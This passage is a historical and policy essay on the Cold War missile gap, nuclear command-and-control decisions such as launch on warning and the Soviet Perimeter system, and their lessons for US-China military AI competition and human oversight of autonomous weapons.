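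The official forecast of Soviet heavy bombers fell in steps. John Eisenhower, in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, told the president's staff secretary that analysts had acknowledged a production shortfall in the 1957 estimate and had gone much further in 1958, concluding that the Soviets had probably given up a rapid buildup of their current heavy bombers.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

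The Soviets announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Analysts could now drop the bomber forecast without changing their view of Soviet aims. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. The November 1957 estimate projected that the Soviets would have 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. A special estimate in December moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to an internal review by the CIA analyst Howard Stoertz, filed as *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961.

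On November 7, 1957, the Security Resources Panel, a group of scientists, executives and retired officers, gave President Eisenhower the study now called the Gaither report. The panel judged that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) would be "almost completely vulnerable" (Security Resources Panel, 1957). It wanted the first American ICBM force raised from 80 missiles to 600 and the bombers ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and the annual defense budget was then $38 billion. The panel also admitted that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

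By 1960 the agencies no longer agreed. The table gives their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961 and mid-1963. The Soviets had 4 launchers in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963, according to a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in Bird and Bird's collection. Most of the forecasts come from that history, but the August 1960 forecasts come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

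| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200; 350–450 | 185; 640 | Low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | 150; 400 | 200; 700 | 50; 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100; 150–300 | At least 120; 550 | "A few"; 100–200 |

Even the lowest numerical forecast for mid-1961 was more than twelve times the true number of Soviet ICBMs. By June 1961 the majority was estimating the current force rather than forecasting it, and its lower figure was still 50 when the true number was 4. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts only two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. Either way, the United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

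### What the satellites found

For three years, the evidence against the missile gap was mainly that nobody could find signs of it. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that this could not be right. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country about to field hundreds must have run more than six. Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests, but the low count could also mean that the forecast was wrong, and over the next few months Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to that view.

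A panel of outside missile experts had expected the Soviets to have run 30 to 40 tests by July 1959. In August it learned that they had run 25, and it concluded that the program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. By April 1960 another group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated from American experience that a large deployment on the forecast schedule might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of such a workforce.

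The Air Force replied that American spies were looking in the wrong places. SAC intelligence officers showed visitors charts and photographs of missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Much of the Soviet Union had not been photographed, so a lack of evidence could not settle the dispute. U-2 flights over the country ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

In August 1960, the first successful mission of Corona, a secret series of photographic satellites, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. As coverage spread, analysts found that suspected missile sites were something else or that construction there had barely begun. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax that suited Premier Nikita Khrushchev. In September the agencies made a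 "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate that the State Department published.

The Soviets had mostly chosen not to deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6; they were not hiding it. The missile weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used supercooled fuel that crews could not store in it for long. According to Stoertz's review, American analysts eventually concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to field only a handful and wait for a better missile.

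### Why the estimates were wrong

The basic mistake was to treat what the Soviets could build as what they would build. Analysts projected how many missiles Soviet factories seemed able to build, and politicians compared that figure with the number the United States planned to buy. This comparison would have produced a gap even if the two countries had been identical. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that intelligence agencies had started to estimate what the Soviets probably would do. Senators were suspicious, and Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking why the administration had changed the "yardstick".

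The analysts knew their evidence was weak. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note for Dulles to use in briefing Congress, which Stoertz later found in the files. Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the agencies would rather not give numbers. They gave them because ICBMs were the one threat the country couldn't answer, and military planners needed something to plan against. Policymakers therefore received guesses in the form of a range, which looks more like a measurement than an admission of ignorance would.

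American analysts filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions about Soviet intentions. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. This suggests that the American error came partly from how analysts interpreted the evidence, not only from how little they had.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. He also boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. A weaker rival has good reason to exaggerate its strength and speed, so its public statements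 are poor evidence of either.

Budget interests also favored high estimates. More Soviet missiles meant more targets for American bombers and greater expected losses, and both justified a larger Air Force. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, gave the lowest estimates and came closest to the truth, but others dismissed their estimates because their interest was so obvious. The Navy also had a record of underrating Soviet science, since its intelligence chief had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

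The highest estimates reached the public through electoral politics. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary preparing to run for president, took Lanphier's figures to Dulles and Eisenhower. John Kennedy said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons" in the early 1960s. Day partly defends Kennedy in *Of myths and missiles*, arguing that definitive photographs of the unexplored regions came only in late 1961 and that until then a senator could reasonably side with the generals.

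Eisenhower had better grounds for doubt, because he knew about the U-2 and had ordered a review of the bomber gap, which had turned out not to exist. He could not reveal the U-2 program, so senators who heard him deny the missile gap assumed he was misinformed. Secrecy misled experts too. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles and thought these numbers were generous. After 1958 they received only Air Force figures and did not know that other services were forecasting 50.

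The belief that the Soviet Union was ahead changed American policy, though not always as one would expect of a frightened state. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programs. The Air Force adopted the Gaither panel's ideas that brought it more aircraft and flying time, such as dispersing bombers and keeping some airborne, but it resisted hardened shelters, which might have made those measures unnecessary. Even Eisenhower, who doubted the gap, gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

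### When estimates ran too low

American forecasters made the opposite error in the decade after the missile gap. Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist whose 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had spread alarm about SAC's vulnerability, compared the forecasts that defense secretaries gave Congress in the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he found that most of the forecasts had been too low.

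The scale of the Soviet buildup helps to explain this. In an estimate published by the State Department, the agencies expected the Soviets to have 250 to 350 ICBM launchers by mid-1965. By October 1972 they had about 1,527, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault, an archive of government records. The two figures cover different years, so the difference does not by itself show an error. In its much-ridiculed dissent of June 1961, the Air Force had forecast 1,450 launchers for mid-1966. That date was far too early, but the Soviets eventually had slightly more launchers than the Air Force forecast.

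Estimates then became too high again. In the mid-1970s the Soviets began to put several warheads on each missile, and some projections gave them as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. They were adding about 500 a year, which would have added 5,000 in ten years. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do, and that the "window" in which that force might have disarmed America never existed.

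Given these reversals, it is unsafe to dismiss a present fear just because the missile gap was false. Analysts overestimated rivals when they lacked evidence and had just suffered a shock, and underestimated them when overestimating had recently embarrassed them. This suggests that a forecast depends heavily on the previous mistake.

### The AI gap between the United States and China

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI mostly concern models built by companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared them using results from a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26 percent in January 2024 and by 1.70 percent in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American models by an average of about seven months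 since 2023.

The American lead in computing power is wider. In Epoch's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, about three-quarters of the capacity was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and could easily have missed a secret military one.

There is much less evidence about military capability. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese armed forces from 2023 and 2024. Contract awards show what an army is buying, but not whether the product works or how quickly a unit can use it. In August 2023, the Pentagon promised to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years under a program called Replicator. News reports at the deadline put the total in the hundreds. A Chinese analyst who had counted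 the announced systems as fielded would have overestimated American capability, repeating the mistake of 1957.

Both governments have reasons to think themselves at risk, though Americans may fear losing a lead and Chinese officers may fear never closing the gap. In 2021 a commission that Congress had created to study AI and national security warned that China could surpass the United States within a decade, and in 2025 the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Chinese experts often think China is behind. Sam Bresnick of CSET read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defense experts worried about technical obstacles to using AI in command. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent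 or less.

Commercial interest is as visible in claims about China's AI as it was at Convair. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, but soon softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China and lighter regulation at home.

### Why a gap in models is not a gap in tempo

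Engagement tempo depends on sensors, the weapon's onboard processor, missile flight time and the rules on who must approve the shot, so a better language model does not make a weapon fire sooner. The Phalanx gun fires in seconds with software far simpler than any chatbot's. Decision tempo depends on how quickly reports reach a headquarters and how many officers must sign an order. Adoption tempo depends on budgets, testing and training. A seven-month lag between companies matters little if one army needs two years to field a model and the other needs four.

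Faster software can save little time when an officer must still approve each attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one side's software identifies a target in two seconds and the other side's in four, and that on both sides an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the attack. The totals are 32 and 34 seconds, so software that is twice as fast saves about 6 percent. If both sides remove the officer, the totals fall to two and four seconds, and the better software halves the time. A lead in software therefore becomes a large lead in speed only after the human step is removed. Removing that step is tempting because it accounts for almost all of the delay. A ranking of models cannot confirm that a rival has dropped human oversight, because that depends on the rival's rules.

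Outsiders would struggle to correct a mistaken claim about a rival's autonomous weapons the way Corona satellite photographs corrected US estimates of the missile gap. A satellite can photograph the roads, railways and workers that a launch site needs, but not the software setting that separates a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one.

### The dispute over the words "arms race"

Wohlstetter objected to the phrase "arms race" as well as to the forecasts. A race implies that each side speeds up because the other does, yet American spending on strategic forces had been falling while the Soviet buildup continued. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "misleads as much as it informs". But he thought the public was partly justified in using it, because each superpower treated the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programs almost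 desperately.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge applied the objection to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if one existed. They argued that talk of a race can make governments more fearful and less willing to cooperate, and can encourage developers to cut corners on safety even if no rival is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superhuman AI in the way many Americans described.

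Scharre came to a similar conclusion about weapons in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually use "arms race" to mean that rivals are expanding their forces or military spending abnormally fast, and spending on military AI was too small a share of defense budgets to qualify. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so countries would adopt it whatever their rivals did.

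He still saw two dangers in the competition, neither of which requires unusual spending. Armies might field systems before testing them properly, and each side's attempts to react faster could speed up combat for both until people could no longer follow it.

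## What earlier fears of being too slow did to command and control

Governments feared deciding too slowly long before they had AI. In 1914 they feared that a rival would finish mobilizing its army first. In the Cold War they feared that a nuclear strike would destroy their weapons, or kill the people entitled to fire them, before anyone could give an order. Enough records are now open to examine what leaders feared in each case, whether they were right, how they changed the control of their forces, and what else might explain those changes.

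### The mobilization timetables of 1914

Continental armies in 1914 consisted largely of reservists, who needed days or weeks to report for duty and travel to the frontier by rail. General staffs planned the train schedules years ahead, and Germany's plan had the least slack. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so it planned to beat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia could assemble its full strength. Each day that Russia mobilized before Germany did reduced the time available. German generals also thought Germany's position would get worse, because Russia was enlarging its army and building railways toward the German border in a program due to finish in 1917.

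Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) blamed the First World War largely on the faith in attack that Jervis had also noted. Van Evera argued that when states think the attacker has the advantage, "threatening actions force stronger and faster reactions", and governments keep their plans more secret, so a rival can't tell which of its own moves will set off a reaction.

The belief in attack was wrong, as trench warfare made clear within months. The narrower fear about Russian speed was partly right. Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, sooner than the Germans had expected, but they did far less damage than German planners had feared. A single German army defeated one of them at Tannenberg by the end of the month.

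Leaders in 1914 lost time and alternatives, although no government handed the decision for war to subordinates and people approved every step. In 1913, the German General Staff had dropped its plan for a war in the east alone. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped that France might stay out and told his chief of staff to send the whole army against Russia. The general refused because no such plan was ready. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilization on the evening of July 29 and ordered it again the next day, after his ministers and generals warned him that delay would leave Russia unready.

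The political scientist Keir Lieber disputes Van Evera's account in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, and that they expected the fighting to be long and bloody. The timetables alone cannot settle the argument, because a leader who wants a war and a leader who is afraid of being late will both order mobilization on the same day. Van Evera's explanation fits the German leaders less well than it fits the Tsar, who changed his mind when his advisers argued about time.

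### Eisenhower's permission in advance

President Eisenhower pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to a handful of American commanders in case they could not reach him. He started in the mid-1950s with nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers over the United States (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He signed a broader authorization on May 22, 1957, and approved the detailed instructions in late 1959.

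The conditions were fairly strict. An early draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited commanders to the size and number of weapons needed for the target and required them to report to the president immediately. The later instructions covered only major attacks, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad, and the permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions also covered non-nuclear attacks. If Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

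Eisenhower edited the drafts himself to stop anyone from assuming this authority by accident. At a June 1958 meeting he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require "greater delegation". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the allies would find out anyway and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces.

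The policy arose from the fear that an attack would kill the president or cut him off before he could respond. That fear was reasonable once missiles could cross the Arctic in half an hour. But the missile gap cannot have started the policy, because the 1957 authorization came three months before the first successful Soviet ICBM test. Bombers and fragile communications are more likely causes. The policy also outlasted the missile gap. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that gets secret documents declassified, has obtained records of such instructions from both the Eisenhower and Johnson administrations.

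Those records also show that control was loosest in air defense. Presidents accepted the "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. American plans called for thousands of these air defense weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2010). This looser control resembles the Pentagon's present exemption for supervised defensive weapons, although the Cold War weapons were nuclear and their targets had crews.

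Fear of a fast attack explains the air-defense permission well but the European one less well, because an invasion by tanks takes days. Eisenhower already expected to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in Europe, trusted his commanders, and thought Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves. Burr regards it as an open question why civilian leaders accepted so much risk.

### Launch on warning

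The Joint Chiefs of Staff used "launch under attack" as a synonym for launch on warning, which is firing before the enemy's warheads land. Some commanders used the phrase only for a launch that waited for firmer confirmation of an attack.

Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Air Force planners favored launching on warning and that civilian officials resisted it for about twenty years. Around 1960, a National Security Council board thought it "questionable" that the United States would ever fire missiles, which cannot be called back, in response to a warning system's alert. According to a witness, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told a general that the country would never do so, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners called launching on warning the best military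 response to one kind of submarine attack but "politically unacceptable". The next year, a White House analyst reported that half the initial alerts from one type of radar were false.

In the 1970s, new satellites increased the warning time for a Soviet ICBM attack from about 15 minutes to nearly 30, and American officials came to fear that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, saw three possible responses in 1970: acquire the ability to strike first, launch on warning, or move the missiles to sea. He called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but conceded that the country might be forced into it.

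Estimates differed on whether 30 minutes was enough. Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas allowed 4 minutes to send and decode an order and 11 more for launch crews to carry it out, which left about 15 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, find the president and decide. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said crews needed at most 3 minutes. A 1981 Pentagon report considered a harder case, in which Soviet submarines fired at American command posts first. That left 3.5 minutes, and no combination of procedures was fast enough.

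On October 1, 1979, the U.S. war plan gained an option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack. This change meets the two tests for evidence better than any other case here, because it has a date and the officials who made it recorded their reason. Harold Brown's Defense Department called it an interim measure to strengthen deterrence while the missiles remained vulnerable. The fear was mistaken on its main point if Podvig is right that the Soviets never had a force able to disarm the United States. But when American officials told President Carter that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could launch in about three minutes, their estimate was close to what Podvig later found in Soviet records.

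The president still had to give the order, so a human remained in the loop, but there was less time for review. Some of Carter's own analysts objected to this, writing that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Fear was only one cause. The satellites made the option possible, and Blair remembered practicing launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, years before it entered the plan. Officials also liked keeping the Soviets uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it no disadvantage to "appear irrational to the Soviets" on the subject. But a state that hints at looser controls than it has gives its rival a reason to loosen its own. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, had noticed this danger in 1970,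 when a Soviet general seemed convinced that American manuals already assumed launch on warning.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). A high-level commission, set up to settle a quarrel between missile designers, recommended absorbing an attack before retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars were too close to home to give leaders useful warning time. Witnesses in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) said Premier Alexei Kosygin would not even allow discussion of launching on warning. Scholars disagree about what followed. Blair argued that launch on warning later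 became central to Soviet plans, and *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis based on many of the same interviews, found extensive preparations for it.

A state can wait out a nuclear attack before retaliating only if it can still send the launch order afterward. A. S. Kalashnikov, a senior missile tester whose interview Hines collected, calculated that only 2 percent of surviving Soviet silos could launch, because communications were so poor. Institutes in the missile industry and the rocket forces put the figure at 6 or 10 percent. Kalashnikov also counted eight fully protected American command centers and no Soviet ones, and a single military cable ran from Moscow to the Far East. The Soviets were therefore right to think their command system was fragile. They were less clearly right about American plans, which included an option to strike first on firm evidence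 of Soviet preparations but did not call for an unprovoked attack.

Perimeter was one Soviet response to the fear of being too slow. In peacetime the Soviet launch network could not physically carry a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the top leaders could send a "preliminary command" that switched the network on without firing anything. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If explosions came, and both the leaders and the main command post had gone silent, officers at a reserve post could order a launch. Perimeter's rockets would fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified the launches as a test of Perimeter. The system went on duty in 1985.

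Writers have disagreed about how automatic the Soviet Dead Hand was. Blair described warheads that would launch automatically once the top commanders were dead, and RAND analysts described a launch without oversight from national leaders. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers in the bunker, while a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man with a button. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a launch without national leaders can still require a person to act.

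Soviet engineers studied a version without that person, in which sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure would fire the command rockets. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that the Soviets found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger existed and that leaders would have turned it on only in a crisis. The best evidence against their account is a 1985 document published in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), in which Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He would hardly have complained if the country already had one. Podvig concludes that the system never operated in the automatic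 mode.

Perimeter loosened control in one respect, since it let a few officers order a nuclear strike after their superiors had died. But it also gave leaders a reason to wait. A general secretary could send the preliminary command, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed, so he did not have to decide whether to launch based only on a radar signal.

### Locks, silos and submarines

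Kennedy tightened control during the same rivalry. On June 6, 1962, he ordered permissive action links for every American nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons held by both American and allied forces. By March 1963 the program had the highest national priority.

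The officials' recorded worries had nothing to do with Soviet speed. They feared "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", the National Security Archive reports, and Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way. The decision on the locks came nine months after American agencies slashed their estimate of Soviet missiles, but given these worries, the timing is weak evidence that states tighten controls when they stop fearing a faster rival.

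Officials had bought the Minuteman missile for its speed, and in 1962 the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that crews would be able to launch the first twenty within thirty seconds. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for the missiles until they had a feasibility report, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The reason for the delay may have been purely technical.

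Governments could also respond to a fast attack by building forces that would survive it. McNamara refused to deploy an early-warning satellite in 1962 partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. Bombers could take off on warning and turn back if the warning was false. Missile submarines were so hard to find that some American officials in the early 1970s thought vulnerable silos hardly mattered. Similarly, a Soviet planning document assumed that only about 15 percent of truck-mounted missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Such forces reduce the loss from acting second, as in the earlier game, and leave the decision with a person.

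Keeping bombers on alert risked nuclear accidents. American bombers on airborne alert crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Podvig thinks the Soviet decision not to keep bombers on high alert did more than anything else to limit Soviet nuclear accidents, though the Soviet navy lost three submarines and 25 nuclear weapons at sea.

Silos protected missiles less well as the missiles aimed at them became more accurate. By Kalashnikov's figures, American missiles typically missed by 4 kilometers in 1960 but by 250 meters in 1985, close enough to destroy a silo that would have survived the earlier miss. Soviet missiles were also becoming more accurate, which is why Americans feared for their Minuteman missiles in the 1970s.

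### What short warning did in practice

Early on November 9, 1979, five weeks after the launch-under-attack option took effect, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to call the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing on an overloaded computer. A failed computer chip produced another false warning on June 3, 1980. The McDonnell Douglas analysts had called the chance of a false alarm from any single system "negligible". William Odom, a White House staff officer, had been more accurate when he wrote, shortly before the November alarm, that the warning system was "just not good enough" for the new option, which the United States kept despite the false alarms.

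The best-known Soviet alarm came on the night of September 26, 1983. A satellite system that had entered service nine months earlier reported one American missile and then several more, and its computer automatically passed the alarm up the chain. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not see the launches on the visual display and reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, that a surprise attack was unlikely, and that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Investigators found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult light. The incident is close to a real precedent for Altmann and Sauer's imagined swarm, which mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame.

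Podvig questions the popular view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", because higher command posts would probably have recognized the error too. At most, they would have sent the preliminary command, and Soviet procedure then required them to wait for explosions. If he is right, the decision in the 1960s to ride out an attack protected the world at least as much as Petrov did.

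Less famous episodes support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his equipment in training mode to show it off to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, which a command center cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty missile command posts an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognized it as a mistake. Soviet officers distrusted their equipment because it often failed, so they checked. With more reliable equipment they would have had less reason to check, and automation bias would have been a greater danger on the rare occasions when the equipment was wrong.

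### RYaN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s the Soviet security service, the KGB, and its allies ran a project called RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war. The exercise came weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and shortly before American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany. The commander of Soviet missile defenses later described those missiles as a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

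Many historians believe that Soviet leaders mistook NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise for cover for a real attack and considered striking first. The subtitle of a document collection edited by Nate Jones describes it as the exercise that almost triggered nuclear war. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue the opposite. He found that RYaN, the Soviet program for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was still little more than a research and development project in 1983 and for years afterward, so it could not have produced a warning. He also quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling his East German counterpart in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

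Miles argues persuasively that there was no plan to strike first, but the fear itself is harder to dismiss. Nearly all the Soviet officials in the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Some had drawn that conclusion from satellite photographs, which showed American silos thinly protected and close together. They reasoned that a force that could not survive an attack must be meant to strike first. The same weakness had led Americans to consider launching on warning.

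But those officials were speaking after the Cold War, and a general fear of a first strike does not prove that anyone expected one that November. More important for the question of control, no one has produced an order from the week of Able Archer that gave launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to a machine. The Soviets did move in the early 1980s toward launching while an attack was still under way, but even then they planned to wait for the first explosions.

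### How far the nuclear record carries over

| Case | Fear | Was it accurate? | What changed in control | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 timetables | A rival would mobilize first | Partly; attack was weaker than planners thought | Less time and fewer options | German leaders wanted war |
| Eisenhower's pre-delegation | An attack would cut off the president | Yes on flight times, no on missile numbers | Commanders gained conditional authority | Poor communications; plans for early nuclear use |
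| Launch on warning | Minuteman would die in its silos | Largely not | Less time for the president's review | New satellites; deterrence by uncertainty |
| Perimeter | A strike would silence Moscow | Yes on weak communications | A reserve crew could order a launch | Pressure from military industry |
| Permissive action links | Theft or unauthorized use | Plausible | Tighter | Not about Soviet speed |
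| Submarines and hardened silos | A first strike would disarm the country | Varied over time | No one lost authority | Rivalry between services; cost |

In the four cases of loosening, governments shortened the time for a decision or gave it to other people. No government is known to have removed people from the decision to fire. The belief that the enemy was fast probably mattered most in the case of launch on warning. The Soviet rejection of an automatic trigger shows that even a well-founded fear of decapitation did not have to lead to automation.

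Restraint with nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how states will treat conventional ones. A false nuclear launch might have been as bad as the attack it was meant to answer, and when an accident would do as much harm as defeat, delegating is never worthwhile. The stakes are lower in conventional war, but if the harm from accidents, the gain from speed and the loss from slowness all shrink tenfold, the threshold for delegating stays the same. It falls only if the harm from accidents shrinks by a larger proportion than the harm from defeat. That is most likely in air defense, where American presidents came closest to granting automatic permission in the 1950s.

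Conventional forces also lack the pause that made the nuclear false alarms harmless. Under Soviet nuclear procedure, officers could misread a warning without launching anything, but the Soviet pilot who shot down the Korean airliner could not undo his shot. A senior KGB officer said afterward that the Soviets would have held their fire if they had known the plane carried passengers. A human had approved the shot based on a mistaken identification, which more speed would not have corrected.

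A nuclear launch needs one decision, made by a few people under written procedures that historians can recover decades later. An army using drones makes thousands of small decisions a day and may keep no lasting record of how it made each one. For many of these weapons, the kind of evidence that dates the American change to October 1, 1979 may never exist.

The two kinds of force are also connected. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles had been launched against it. In 2024 it widened the condition to include a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means", without specifying that the attack must be nuclear. Podvig thinks the wording may serve mainly to keep opponents uncertain, and he doubts that the underlying procedures have changed. But a large, fast raid by conventional drones and missiles could now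 meet a published condition for nuclear use.

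## Reasons governments gave for changing their rules, 2023 to 2026

Historians can date the American launch-under-attack option to a single day because officials recorded what they changed and why. Governments have begun to leave similar records about military AI, most of them American. When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, its explanation did not mention any rival's speed. Between January and June 2026, the Trump administration adopted a strategy for military AI, a new doctrine for choosing targets, and a presidential memorandum ordering a rewrite of the directive. Officials mentioned adversaries in all three documents but described the threat differently in each.

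### A race with the United States in front

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", so speed wins, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't behave entirely as people intend. He was therefore telling the department to field systems that might misbehave, because he thought waiting was more dangerous.

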